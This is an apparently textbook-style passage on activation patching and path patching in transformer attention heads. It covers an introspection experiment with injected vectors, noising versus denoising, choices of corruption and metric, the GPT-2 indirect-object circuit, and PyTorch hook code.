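*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of redirection to study how models report changes to their own activations. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each prompt listed ten labelled words and warned the model that someone might have altered its activations at one of them. In some runs, the researchers added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one word. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none". The prompt text was the same with or without the added vector, and they scored only the first answer token, so the model couldn't infer the change from anything it had already written.

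Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models named the altered position in 44 to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. The researchers had selected the concepts because the models located them well. The added vectors were three to six times as long as the activation they changed, but length alone didn't explain the result, because random vectors of the same length gave less than 7% accuracy in every model.

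To find the heads responsible, Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from an unaltered run. Replacing most heads' outputs barely changed accuracy. The largest drops came from one or two heads in a single layer: 24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen, 17.24 in Llama, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma. These "router heads" attended more to the token just after the altered word. The researchers then altered the word at one position but forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different position. They ran 270,000 trials per model for each way of labelling the words.

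| Model | Correct position before redirection | "None" before redirection | New position after redirection | Altered position after redirection | "None" after redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 37.7% | 63.2% | 1.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 25.3% | 70.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 23.8% | 36.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and Llama, the answer followed the redirected attention. Both models named the new position more often than they had named the altered one before the intervention, probably because redirection puts all of a head's attention on one token. Nothing had been altered at the new position, so the heads must carry the label of the position they attend to rather than evidence of an alteration there. The share of "none" answers changed by only 5 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that other parts of the model largely determine whether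 it reports anything.

A separate experiment supports this. Zou and colleagues identified 32 "gate heads" in earlier layers and replaced their outputs with those from an unaltered run. The share of "none" answers in Qwen rose from 37.7% to 81.5%, and it was still 76.3% when the router heads' outputs were replaced with those from an altered run.

Gemma's result is weaker. When the labels were digits in order, it output the altered position more often than the new one (46.7% against 35.5%). Gemma probably also carries the same information through other routes. Replacing a single head can miss these routes for the same reason it misses backups.

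### Measuring side effects

An intervention that changes the target behaviour may also damage the rest of the model. The most basic check is to leave the hook on while the model reads ordinary text and compare its average loss with that of the unedited model. It is also worth measuring how much the whole next-token distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

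where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the edit. $D$ is 0 when nothing changes. It can reveal a shift even when the correct token keeps the same probability and the loss stays put.

Average loss over ordinary text can hide damage to a rare ability. If an edit adds 2 to the loss on one token in 200, the average rises by only 0.01. The test set should therefore include tasks that might depend on the edited head, such as copying a repeated string or continuing a list, along with tasks that shouldn't. Accuracy can also hide changes. If an edit breaks ten correct answers out of 100 and fixes ten wrong ones, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed, so researchers should count changes in both directions. Gupta and colleagues cite studies of compressed models in which average loss didn't reveal failures on knowledge questions and accuracy stayed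 similar even though answers had changed.

Some scores improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. For example, if an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 early in a text and from 2.6 to 3.2 later on, the gain from context doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although the model predicts worse at both points. Reporting both losses as well as their difference avoids mistaking this for an improvement in the model.

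A drop in performance also has to be compared with a baseline, since removing any 20 heads will do some harm. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing the most induction-like heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads from that layer, in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Matching the layers matters because depth can affect how much damage an ablation does. Zou and colleagues likewise compared their gate heads with ten random sets of heads from the layers they had searched. When the intervention adds a vector, the equivalent control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same place.

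Finally, side effects depend on strength, so the target behaviour and the other measures belong on the same plot over a range of $\alpha$. If ordinary loss starts to rise before the target behaviour changes, the edit is probably working by damaging the model in general. Two methods can be compared fairly by choosing strengths at which their side effects are equal and measuring which one changes the target behaviour more.

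## Evidence from swapping activations between prompts

Ablation removes everything a head contributes, including parts unrelated to the question being studied. Activation patching changes less. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one fact, runs the model on one, and replaces a head's output with the output it produced on the other. Whatever the prompts share, such as grammar and setting, stays mostly the same, so a change in the prediction should come from the fact that differs.

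The method has several other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Some authors also use "activation patching" for steering, which adds or rescales a vector and needs no second prompt. For example, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compares four "activation patching" methods for making models refuse harmful requests, all of which are steering methods. Its results concern the side effects of steering, not the experiments described here.

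### Three runs and a ratio

In this example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, so the right answer becomes "John". The logit difference is logit(Mary) − logit(John) in every run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while a hook saves the head's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt without any edits.
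3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but a hook replaces the head's output with the saved one. All later layers recompute.

The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.4 in the clean run, −3.2 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the patched run. The effect is (0.1 + 3.2) / (3.4 + 3.2) = 3.3 / 6.6 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. A negative effect means the head's clean output pushed the model further towards "John".

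The effects of different heads don't have to add up to 1. If an early head influences the answer only through a later head, patching either one can fully restore the answer, in which case their effects add up to 2.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the same formula for whole layers, single heads and MLPs.

### A sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small

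To find out which heads matter for a prompt pair, a researcher patches them one at a time:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt with a hook on every layer's output projection, and save all the head outputs.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt.
3. For each of the 144 heads, run the corrupted prompt with only that head's output replaced, and compute the effect.
4. Repeat with many pairs of prompts and average the results for each head.

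The following code does the first three steps. It continues the earlier examples, which defined `tok`, `model`, `mary` and `john`.

```python
text = "When Mary and John went to the store, {} gave a drink to"
clean = tok(text.format("John"), return_tensors="pt")
corrupt = tok(text.format("Mary"), return_tensors="pt")
projs = [layer.attn.c_proj for layer in model.transformer.h]
cache = {}

def logit_diff(inputs):
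    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
    return (logits[mary] - logits[john]).item()

def saver(layer):
    def hook(module, args):
        cache[layer] = args[0].clone()
    return hook

def patcher(layer, head):
    part = slice(64 * head, 64 * head + 64)
    def hook(module, args):
        z = args[0].clone()
        z[..., part] = cache[layer][..., part]
        return (z,)
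    return hook

handles = [p.register_forward_pre_hook(saver(i)) for i, p in enumerate(projs)]
ld_clean = logit_diff(clean)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
ld_corrupt = logit_diff(corrupt)

effect = torch.zeros(12, 12)
for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):
        handle = projs[layer].register_forward_pre_hook(patcher(layer, head))
        patched = logit_diff(corrupt)
        handle.remove()
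        effect[layer, head] = (patched - ld_corrupt) / (ld_clean - ld_corrupt)
```

With several pairs, it is safer to average the logit differences first and divide once at the end. If a pair has a clean score of 0.2 and a corrupted score of 0.1, a patch that adds only 0.3 has an effect of 3, and one such pair can distort the average. Dropping pairs where the model gets either prompt wrong also helps.

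This code patches a head at all 14 positions. Patching one position at a time shows where the head acts. In this pair, only positions 9 to 13 can have an effect. The prompts are identical through the comma at position 8, so under the causal mask both runs compute the same activations up to that point. A clearly nonzero effect at any of these earlier positions would mean that the code has a bug. Another test is to patch the whole residual stream after any one layer, at every position. The effect must be 1, apart from rounding error, because all later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run.

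Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then heads, and only then using path patching, which limits a patch to its effect on one later component.

### Denoising and noising

The sweep above inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to see which replacements break the behaviour. The effect of noising is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), so 1 means the patch reduced the logit difference to its corrupted value.

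If the logit difference were just a sum of separate contributions, both directions would give the same answer. A head that contributes 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one would add 3 when denoised and subtract 3 when noised. The directions disagree when components depend on one another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that combines the outputs of A and B:

| | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
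|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | restores the behaviour | no effect |

Denoising A fails with an AND gate because B is still corrupted, and noising A fails with an OR gate because B is still clean. Patching C works in every case. Their paragraph on noising the OR gate twice uses "denoising" where "noising" is meant. Induction is similar to an AND gate, since an induction head needs both the current token and what the previous-token head wrote. A main head and its backup are more like an OR gate, so a denoising sweep can find both heads when a noising sweep may miss them.

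Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while the second word is wrong. Restoring the neuron is enough even though the head remains corrupted, since the model computed the neuron's saved value from the head's clean output. A strong denoising effect therefore shows that the needed information has reached a component, but the component may not have computed it.

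A successful denoising patch shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a successful noising patch shows that an activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Both apply only to the prompts tested and depend on everything that the clean and corrupted prompts have in common.

A component can be sufficient for a task even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, restoring the clean keys and values of the second attention layer fully recovers performance on a copying task. The model doesn't need that layer for the task, because the first attention layer has already written the answer to the residual stream.

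*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising by default. It recommends noising to find components that must stay intact and denoising to find those that can reverse the model's preference on their own.

### What the corrupted prompt isolates

A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object sentence. Adapted to the running example, where the names are Mary, John and John again, they include:

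| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | John | the recipient's name and its position |
| John, Mary … Mary | John | the recipient's name, but not its position |
| Mary, John … Alice | Mary or John | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | Alice or Bob | everything about the names |

Comparing two rows can show what information a head carries. If a head has a large effect with the first corruption and none with the second, it probably carries the position of the recipient's name rather than the name itself.

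Using the names "John, Mary … John" would change only the names' positions, and the right answer would still be "Mary". The clean and corrupted logit differences would then be nearly equal, so normalising the effect would mean dividing by almost zero. The researcher would need a different measure, such as the attention weight that a later head puts on "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making narrow changes to explore what each component tracks, and changing everything at once to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

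Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used two corruptions to split translation into two parts. Their clean prompts contained five example translations. One corruption replaced these with correct translations into various other languages, which removes the information about the target language. The other used unrelated sentences in the right language, which removes the link in meaning between each source sentence and its translation. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each corruption had a Jaccard index of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other. This overlap is small, but two random sets would share only about 5%.

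The same approach works for multiple-choice questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the letter of the correct option or its content, and notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, or the saved positions won't line up. This is why *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches only prompts with replaced or misspelt words, and leaves out those with missing or extra words.

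Swapping activations between two well-matched prompts can still identify the wrong heads. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into the heads that detect the conflict removes the conflict itself. The model then answers correctly, so these heads can be mistaken for the ones that resolve conflicts. The study therefore used direct logit attribution.

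### Measuring the change

The measure of performance also affects which heads look important. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and leaves all other logits alone. How large its effect looks depends on the measure and on how likely "Mary" was before:

| Probability of "Mary" before | Probability after | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.99 | 2 |
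| 25% | 71% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 2 |

**Probability** makes the head look about 37 times as important in the second row as in the first. It can also hide heads that work against the answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. If the corrupted run already gives "Mary" a probability near zero, a head that lowers the "Mary" logit barely changes that probability.

**Log probability** avoids this problem and works well when the answer is unlikely, but it barely changes once the model gives the answer a probability near 1. Neither measure distinguishes heads that affect the choice between Mary and John from heads that make any name more likely.

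**Logit difference** does separate them, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. Its main weakness is that a patch can raise it by damaging the model. In the earlier calculation, a patch moved the logit difference from −3.2 to 0.1, an effect of 0.5. A patch that erased the model's knowledge of both names would leave a difference of about 0, an effect of 0.48. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking whether "Mary" became more likely.

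Accuracy has only two possible values for each prompt, so it can score two patches differently even when their effects are similar. A patch that brings the logit difference to 0.1 gives the correct name the higher logit, and one that brings it to −0.1 doesn't, although their effects are 0.50 and 0.47.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares the whole next-token distribution with that of the clean run. It counts deviations in both directions, so it can detect heads that work against the answer, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Because a translated sentence has many tokens, Lasnier and colleagues instead use it to find the position where the clean and corrupted distributions differ most, then patch the run that predicts that token.

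All of these come from the same logits and cost almost nothing to compute, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several for every patch.

### How much the choices matter

Much of the current advice comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, in which Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the same patching experiments with different corruptions and measures. They either replaced important words with similar ones or added random noise to those words' embeddings, a method Meng and colleagues had used to locate factual knowledge in a model. Adding noise doesn't require a second prompt, but it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

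For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they corrupted only the giver's name, by replacing it with the other name or adding noise. They denoised each head at all positions, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that work against the answer |
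|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Other name | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Other name | divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

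Every head in the table belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues found, but no setting detected more than eight of its 26 heads. All six settings missed the induction head 6.9. They also missed 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three main name movers, which copy the right name into the prediction. Each setting missed at least one of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Name replacement missed both main duplicate-token heads, while noise detected one of them, 3.0, with two of the three measures.

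Zhang and Nanda found the missing name movers when they corrupted different words. They left the giver's name unchanged and either replaced the two names in the first clause with unrelated ones or added noise to them. Five of the six combinations then detected all three name movers, but none detected an S-inhibition head. Changing the first two names affects which names are available to copy, whereas the giver's name determines which of the two the model should choose. A researcher who tries only one corruption may therefore miss a whole stage of the circuit.

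Measuring effects by probability can miss heads that work against the answer, such as head 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the giver with the other name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Probability can't fall below zero, so no head could have an effect below −0.03, and the detection threshold was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though it removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this measure detected neither of the heads that work against the answer, though the logit difference still detected both.

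#### The anomaly at head 0.10

With noisy embeddings, head 0.10 appeared to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On a clean prompt, this duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first, but the pattern largely disappeared under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the head because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

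Zhang and Nanda found signs of the same problem later in the model. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the giver with the other name reversed the names' roles but kept the pattern the same. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after name replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative, but it makes effects measured with noise hard to trust.

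Results on other tasks were also inconsistent. When GPT-2 small had to complete a year range with a later year, noise and replacement detected mostly different heads. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as replacement did. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave the sharper peak. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate how localised a behaviour is, and there is no simple way to correct for its effect.

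The study tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Its detection rule depends on how strong the other heads are. If one of 144 heads had an effect of 1 and nearly all the rest had none, the threshold would be about 0.17, and a head that restored 15% of the logit difference would go undetected.

#### What later work kept and changed

Researchers have mostly followed the advice to replace words instead of adding noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote that noise had seen little recent use, partly because a model can often recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. The advice on measures has had less influence. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites Zhang and Nanda as the reason for using logits, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) still scores heads by probability,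 and Lasnier and colleagues use log probability. The last two papers insert a head's average output over many clean prompts, which keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the task, and averages out the particular words.

Later studies also patch groups of heads more often. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one head often failed to change the answer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because other heads counteracted the change. They instead trained an on–off switch for every head, with a penalty that kept the number of patched heads small.

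### Patching one part of a head

Patching a head's output doesn't show whether the head attended to a different place or found something different there. A researcher can find out by replacing one part of the head's computation at a time:

- A **query patch** replaces the head's query at one position and so changes what the head looks for.
- A **key patch** replaces the keys it compares the query with and so changes what each earlier token appears to offer.
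- An **attention-weight patch** replaces the result of that comparison and leaves the values alone.
- A **value patch** replaces what the head collects and leaves the attention weights alone.
- An **output patch** replaces $z$, which contains the effects of all the other parts.

Suppose a head of size 1 can attend to two tokens. In the clean run, its attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the values are 3 and −1. In the corrupted run, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the values are 1 and −1.

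| Taken from the clean run | Calculation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.6 |
| attention weights | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) | 0.8 |
| values | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.2 |
| both, or the output | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) | 2.6 |

The two separate patches raise $z$ by 1.4 and 0.4, but patching both together raises it by 3.2. $z$ increases most when the head attends to the first token and the value at that token is also the new one, so it would be wrong to split the total effect into a share for attention and a share for values.

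*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used most of these patches on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both images and text. Each image was a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. The question might be which letter is inside the star in one run, and which is inside the heart in the other. The two images had the same shapes in a different order and no letters in common. Gandikota and colleagues chose the pairs so that each kind of information a patch could carry would lead to a different letter.

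The patches replaced the heads' activations at the word naming the shape. In the table, the question in the patched run is about the star, and the saved activations come from the run where the question is about the heart.

| Replaced | Heads | Letter the model then gives | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| queries | top 8 for queries | the one in its own heart | 81.0% |
| image keys | top 8 for keys | the one in its own image where the star was in the other | 83.1% |
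| queries and image keys | both sets | the one in its own image where the heart was in the other | 95.0% |
| outputs | top 16 for outputs | the same as in the row above | 85.9% |
| image values | top 16 for outputs | no change | 95.4% |

The queries therefore encode which shape the question is about, and the keys encode where each shape is. Together they produce a location. At a later token, the model reads the letter at that location from its own image. Patching only the heads' outputs would have shown that they carry a location, but not how they compute it.

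#### Shared keys and rotated queries

In Qwen3-VL-8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so editing the key projection's output would affect all four. Gandikota and colleagues instead recompute the attention scores of only the head they want to patch, using its own query and the other run's keys. For a value patch, they add a correction to the head's output:

$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\,\bigl(v_j^{\text{saved}} - v_j\bigr)$$

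where $S$ is the set of tokens whose values they replace and $A_{ij}$ are the patched run's own attention weights. This requires eager attention. The same method works in Gemma-2-2b. Patching $z$ avoids the problem of sharing, and Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gives this as a reason for choosing it.

In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, it also matters whether a query is saved before or after the rotation. Gandikota and colleagues patch queries after the rotation, which is safe because their two prompts line up token by token. Sen Sharma and colleagues save queries before the rotation. When they take a query from a prompt that asks for the fruit in a list and insert it into one that asks for a vehicle, the head's attention moves to the fruit in the new list. A query saved after the rotation would also carry its position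 from the old prompt, which could be wrong in the new one if the prompts had different lengths.

### Controls for what a patch carries

A patch may work because it inserts the answer itself, and replacing many heads at once may change the answer no matter which heads are replaced. Wessel's study of how models learn rules from examples controls for both possibilities.

Each prompt contains one or more complete three-word patterns made from random words, followed by a new one for the model to finish. Under the rule ABA, the last word repeats the first, and under ABB, it repeats the second. Gemma-2-2b follows the ABA rule on 17% of prompts with one example and 99% with ten.

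Yang and colleagues had earlier divided the heads involved into three stages: abstraction heads turn words into variables, induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads fetch the actual word. Wessel located these heads with two kinds of prompt pair, one that changes the rule but keeps the answer and another that keeps the rule but changes the answer. Mostly the same heads had the largest effects whether the prompt had one example or ten, but the effects were larger with ten. Head 14.0 in Gemma-2-2b, the strongest induction head, had an average effect of 1.4 logits with one example and 9.0 with ten.

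Wessel then saved head outputs from a ten-example prompt (the donor) and inserted them into a one-example prompt. Patching all three stages raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. But the final question used the same words in both prompts, so both had the same answer, and the retrieval heads could have carried over the answer word. Patching only the retrieval heads gave 67% accuracy. Wessel argues that inserting the answer would have raised accuracy to the 99% that the model reaches with ten examples. That argument isn't conclusive, because a few patched heads could carry the answer and still be too weak to override the rest of the model every time.

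The control that uses **a donor with the same rule but other words** is better evidence. The donor's answer word doesn't occur in the target prompt, so inserting that word would make the model answer wrongly. Any improvement must come from something that doesn't depend on the words. Wessel ran this control on the induction heads, with these results for ABA and one example:

| Model | No patch | Induction heads, same words | Induction heads, other words | Share of the gain that remains | Random heads |
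|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the induction heads' activations seem to encode the rule but not the specific words in the prompt. In Gemma and Qwen, roughly a third to a half of the gain from swapping activations depended on the prompt sharing words with the donor prompt, from which the activations were taken.

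The last column gives the control, which patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. In Gemma, this reduced accuracy, so the gain from the induction heads isn't a general effect of inserting activations from a longer prompt. In Llama, it raised accuracy by 7 points, from 59.5% to 66.5%. That could be chance with 200 prompts, but it is a reason to compare the induction heads' 83% with both figures.

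Wessel also patched prompts with no examples, which do not specify the rule. Replacing the outputs of 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads gave 0.5%. The same prompt led to different answers depending on whether the donor followed ABA or ABB, so the rule must have come from the patch.

Gandikota and colleagues used a stricter control, patching random heads from the same layers as the heads under test. For the output patch in the table above, these random heads produced the predicted letter in at most 0.1% of cases. They also used separate prompts for each step, with 200 pairs to rank the heads, 100 to decide how many to patch, and 500 to measure the result. Ranking 1,152 heads and measuring the best ones on the same prompts would overestimate their effect, because some of them would rank highly partly by luck.

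Wessel uses a permutation test to account for heads that rank highly by chance. The test flips the sign of each prompt pair's scores at random, averages the scores for every head and records the largest average. After 5,000 repetitions, a head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of those maxima. Unlike the two-standard-deviation rule, this test accounts for how many heads are tested and how much each head's effect varies between prompts.

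## Evidence from tracing paths between heads

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, which includes the responses of all later heads and MLPs. If patching head 8.6 changes the logit difference, it is still unclear whether head 8.6 raised the "Mary" logit directly or only changed where head 9.9 attends.

Suppose head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later head B outputs twice A's output, and the logit difference is the sum of the two outputs, 1 + 2 = 3. Replacing A's output with 0 lowers the logit difference by 3. If the researcher also holds B at its clean output of 2, the drop is only 1, which is A's direct effect. If only B receives the change, the drop is 2, which is A's effect through B. Direct logit attribution would measure only the direct effect of 1.

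In their study of the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these effects. The method measures how much one head, the sender, affects the prediction through a chosen input of another head, the receiver.

### Path patching with hooks

The method takes an original prompt and a second prompt that lacks the information the task needs. To test whether a sender affects a receiver's query:

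1. Run the second prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its output from step 2 except the sender, which gets its output from step 1. Record the query that the model now computes for the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more and replace only the receiver's query with the recorded one. Everything after it recomputes. Compare the logit difference with that of an unedited run.

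In step 3, the sender's change can reach the receiver only along paths that don't pass through another head. The receiver and all later heads are frozen too, so this run can't show the effect on the prediction. Step 4 is needed to let the change spread.

The following code continues the earlier sweep over GPT-2 small and patches at the final "to".

```python
other = tok("When Sarah and Tom went to the store, James gave a drink to",
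            return_tensors="pt")

def run_hooked(pairs, inputs):
    handles = [register(hook) for register, hook in pairs]
    try:
        return logit_diff(inputs)
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()

def save_heads(inputs):
    z = {}
    def saver(layer):
        def hook(module, args):
            z[layer] = args[0].clone()
        return hook
    run_hooked([(p.register_forward_pre_hook, saver(i))
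                for i, p in enumerate(projs)], inputs)
    return z

z_other, z_clean = save_heads(other), save_heads(clean)    # steps 1 and 2

def path_patch(sender, receiver):              # each is (layer, head)
    (s, h), (r, g) = sender, receiver
    part = slice(64 * h, 64 * h + 64)          # sender's output
    query = slice(64 * g, 64 * g + 64)         # receiver's query
    c_attn = model.transformer.h[r].attn.c_attn
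    saved = {}

    def freeze(layer):
        def hook(module, args):
            z = z_clean[layer].clone()
            if layer == s:
                z[:, -1, part] = z_other[s][:, -1, part]
            return (z,)
        return hook

    def record(module, args, out):
        saved["q"] = out[:, -1, query].clone()

    def insert(module, args, out):
        out = out.clone()
        out[:, -1, query] = saved["q"]
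        return out

    run_hooked([(p.register_forward_pre_hook, freeze(i))
                for i, p in enumerate(projs)]
               + [(c_attn.register_forward_hook, record)], clean)       # step 3
    return run_hooked([(c_attn.register_forward_hook, insert)], clean)  # step 4

print(ld_clean - path_patch((8, 6), (9, 9)))
```

The first two runs can be reused, so each sender requires only two more. Testing all 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 against the query of head 9.9 therefore takes 218 runs per prompt pair. A sender in the same layer as the receiver or a later one cannot affect it, so a measured effect larger than rounding error indicates a bug in the code.

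The researcher measures a head's direct effect on the prediction by using the final residual stream as the receiver. Step 4 is then unnecessary, because the logits from step 3 already show this effect.

"Direct" has a looser meaning here than in direct logit attribution. Step 3 freezes the heads but recomputes the MLPs, so an effect that travels from head 8.6 through the MLP in layer 8 to head 9.9 still counts as direct. Freezing the MLPs as well would exclude it. In models with grouped-query attention, queries are easier to patch than keys or values, because inserting a recorded key or value changes every head in the group.

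### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to seven classes. The table lists them in roughly the order they act on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the repeated name.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the token before was "John" |
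| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and also signal where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
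| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | contribute more once the name movers are off |

Together, these heads do roughly what a person would do to solve the task. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads and detected at most eight of the 26 in any one setting.

#### Working back from the output

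Wang and colleagues found the heads in the reverse order, starting from the logits. Their second prompt replaced the three names with unrelated ones, and they averaged each result over more than 200 pairs.

"Interpretability in the Wild" first measured every head's direct effect on the logits at the final "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. To check that the first three heads copy names in general, the paper multiplied the residual stream at each name after the first MLP by the head's value-output matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

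Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They left out the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so the causal mask prevents its key from depending on which name occurs again later. Four heads, the S-inhibition heads, had the largest effects. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues traced which heads supply the values there. They found two that attend to the first "John" (0.1 and 3.0) and two that attend to "went" (5.5 and 6.9). Tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys also identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less distinct attention patterns. Tracing the induction heads' keys at "went" identified the previous-token heads.

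The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed only the name or only the position. Reversing the position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing the name changed it to only 1.77. The results roughly fit

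$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or the reversed name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much. It seems to be a relative position, since taking these outputs from sentences with longer beginnings left the logit difference unchanged. The induction heads are doing something unusual here. On repeated text they raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit they help to point at a name that the model should not repeat.

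#### The backup heads

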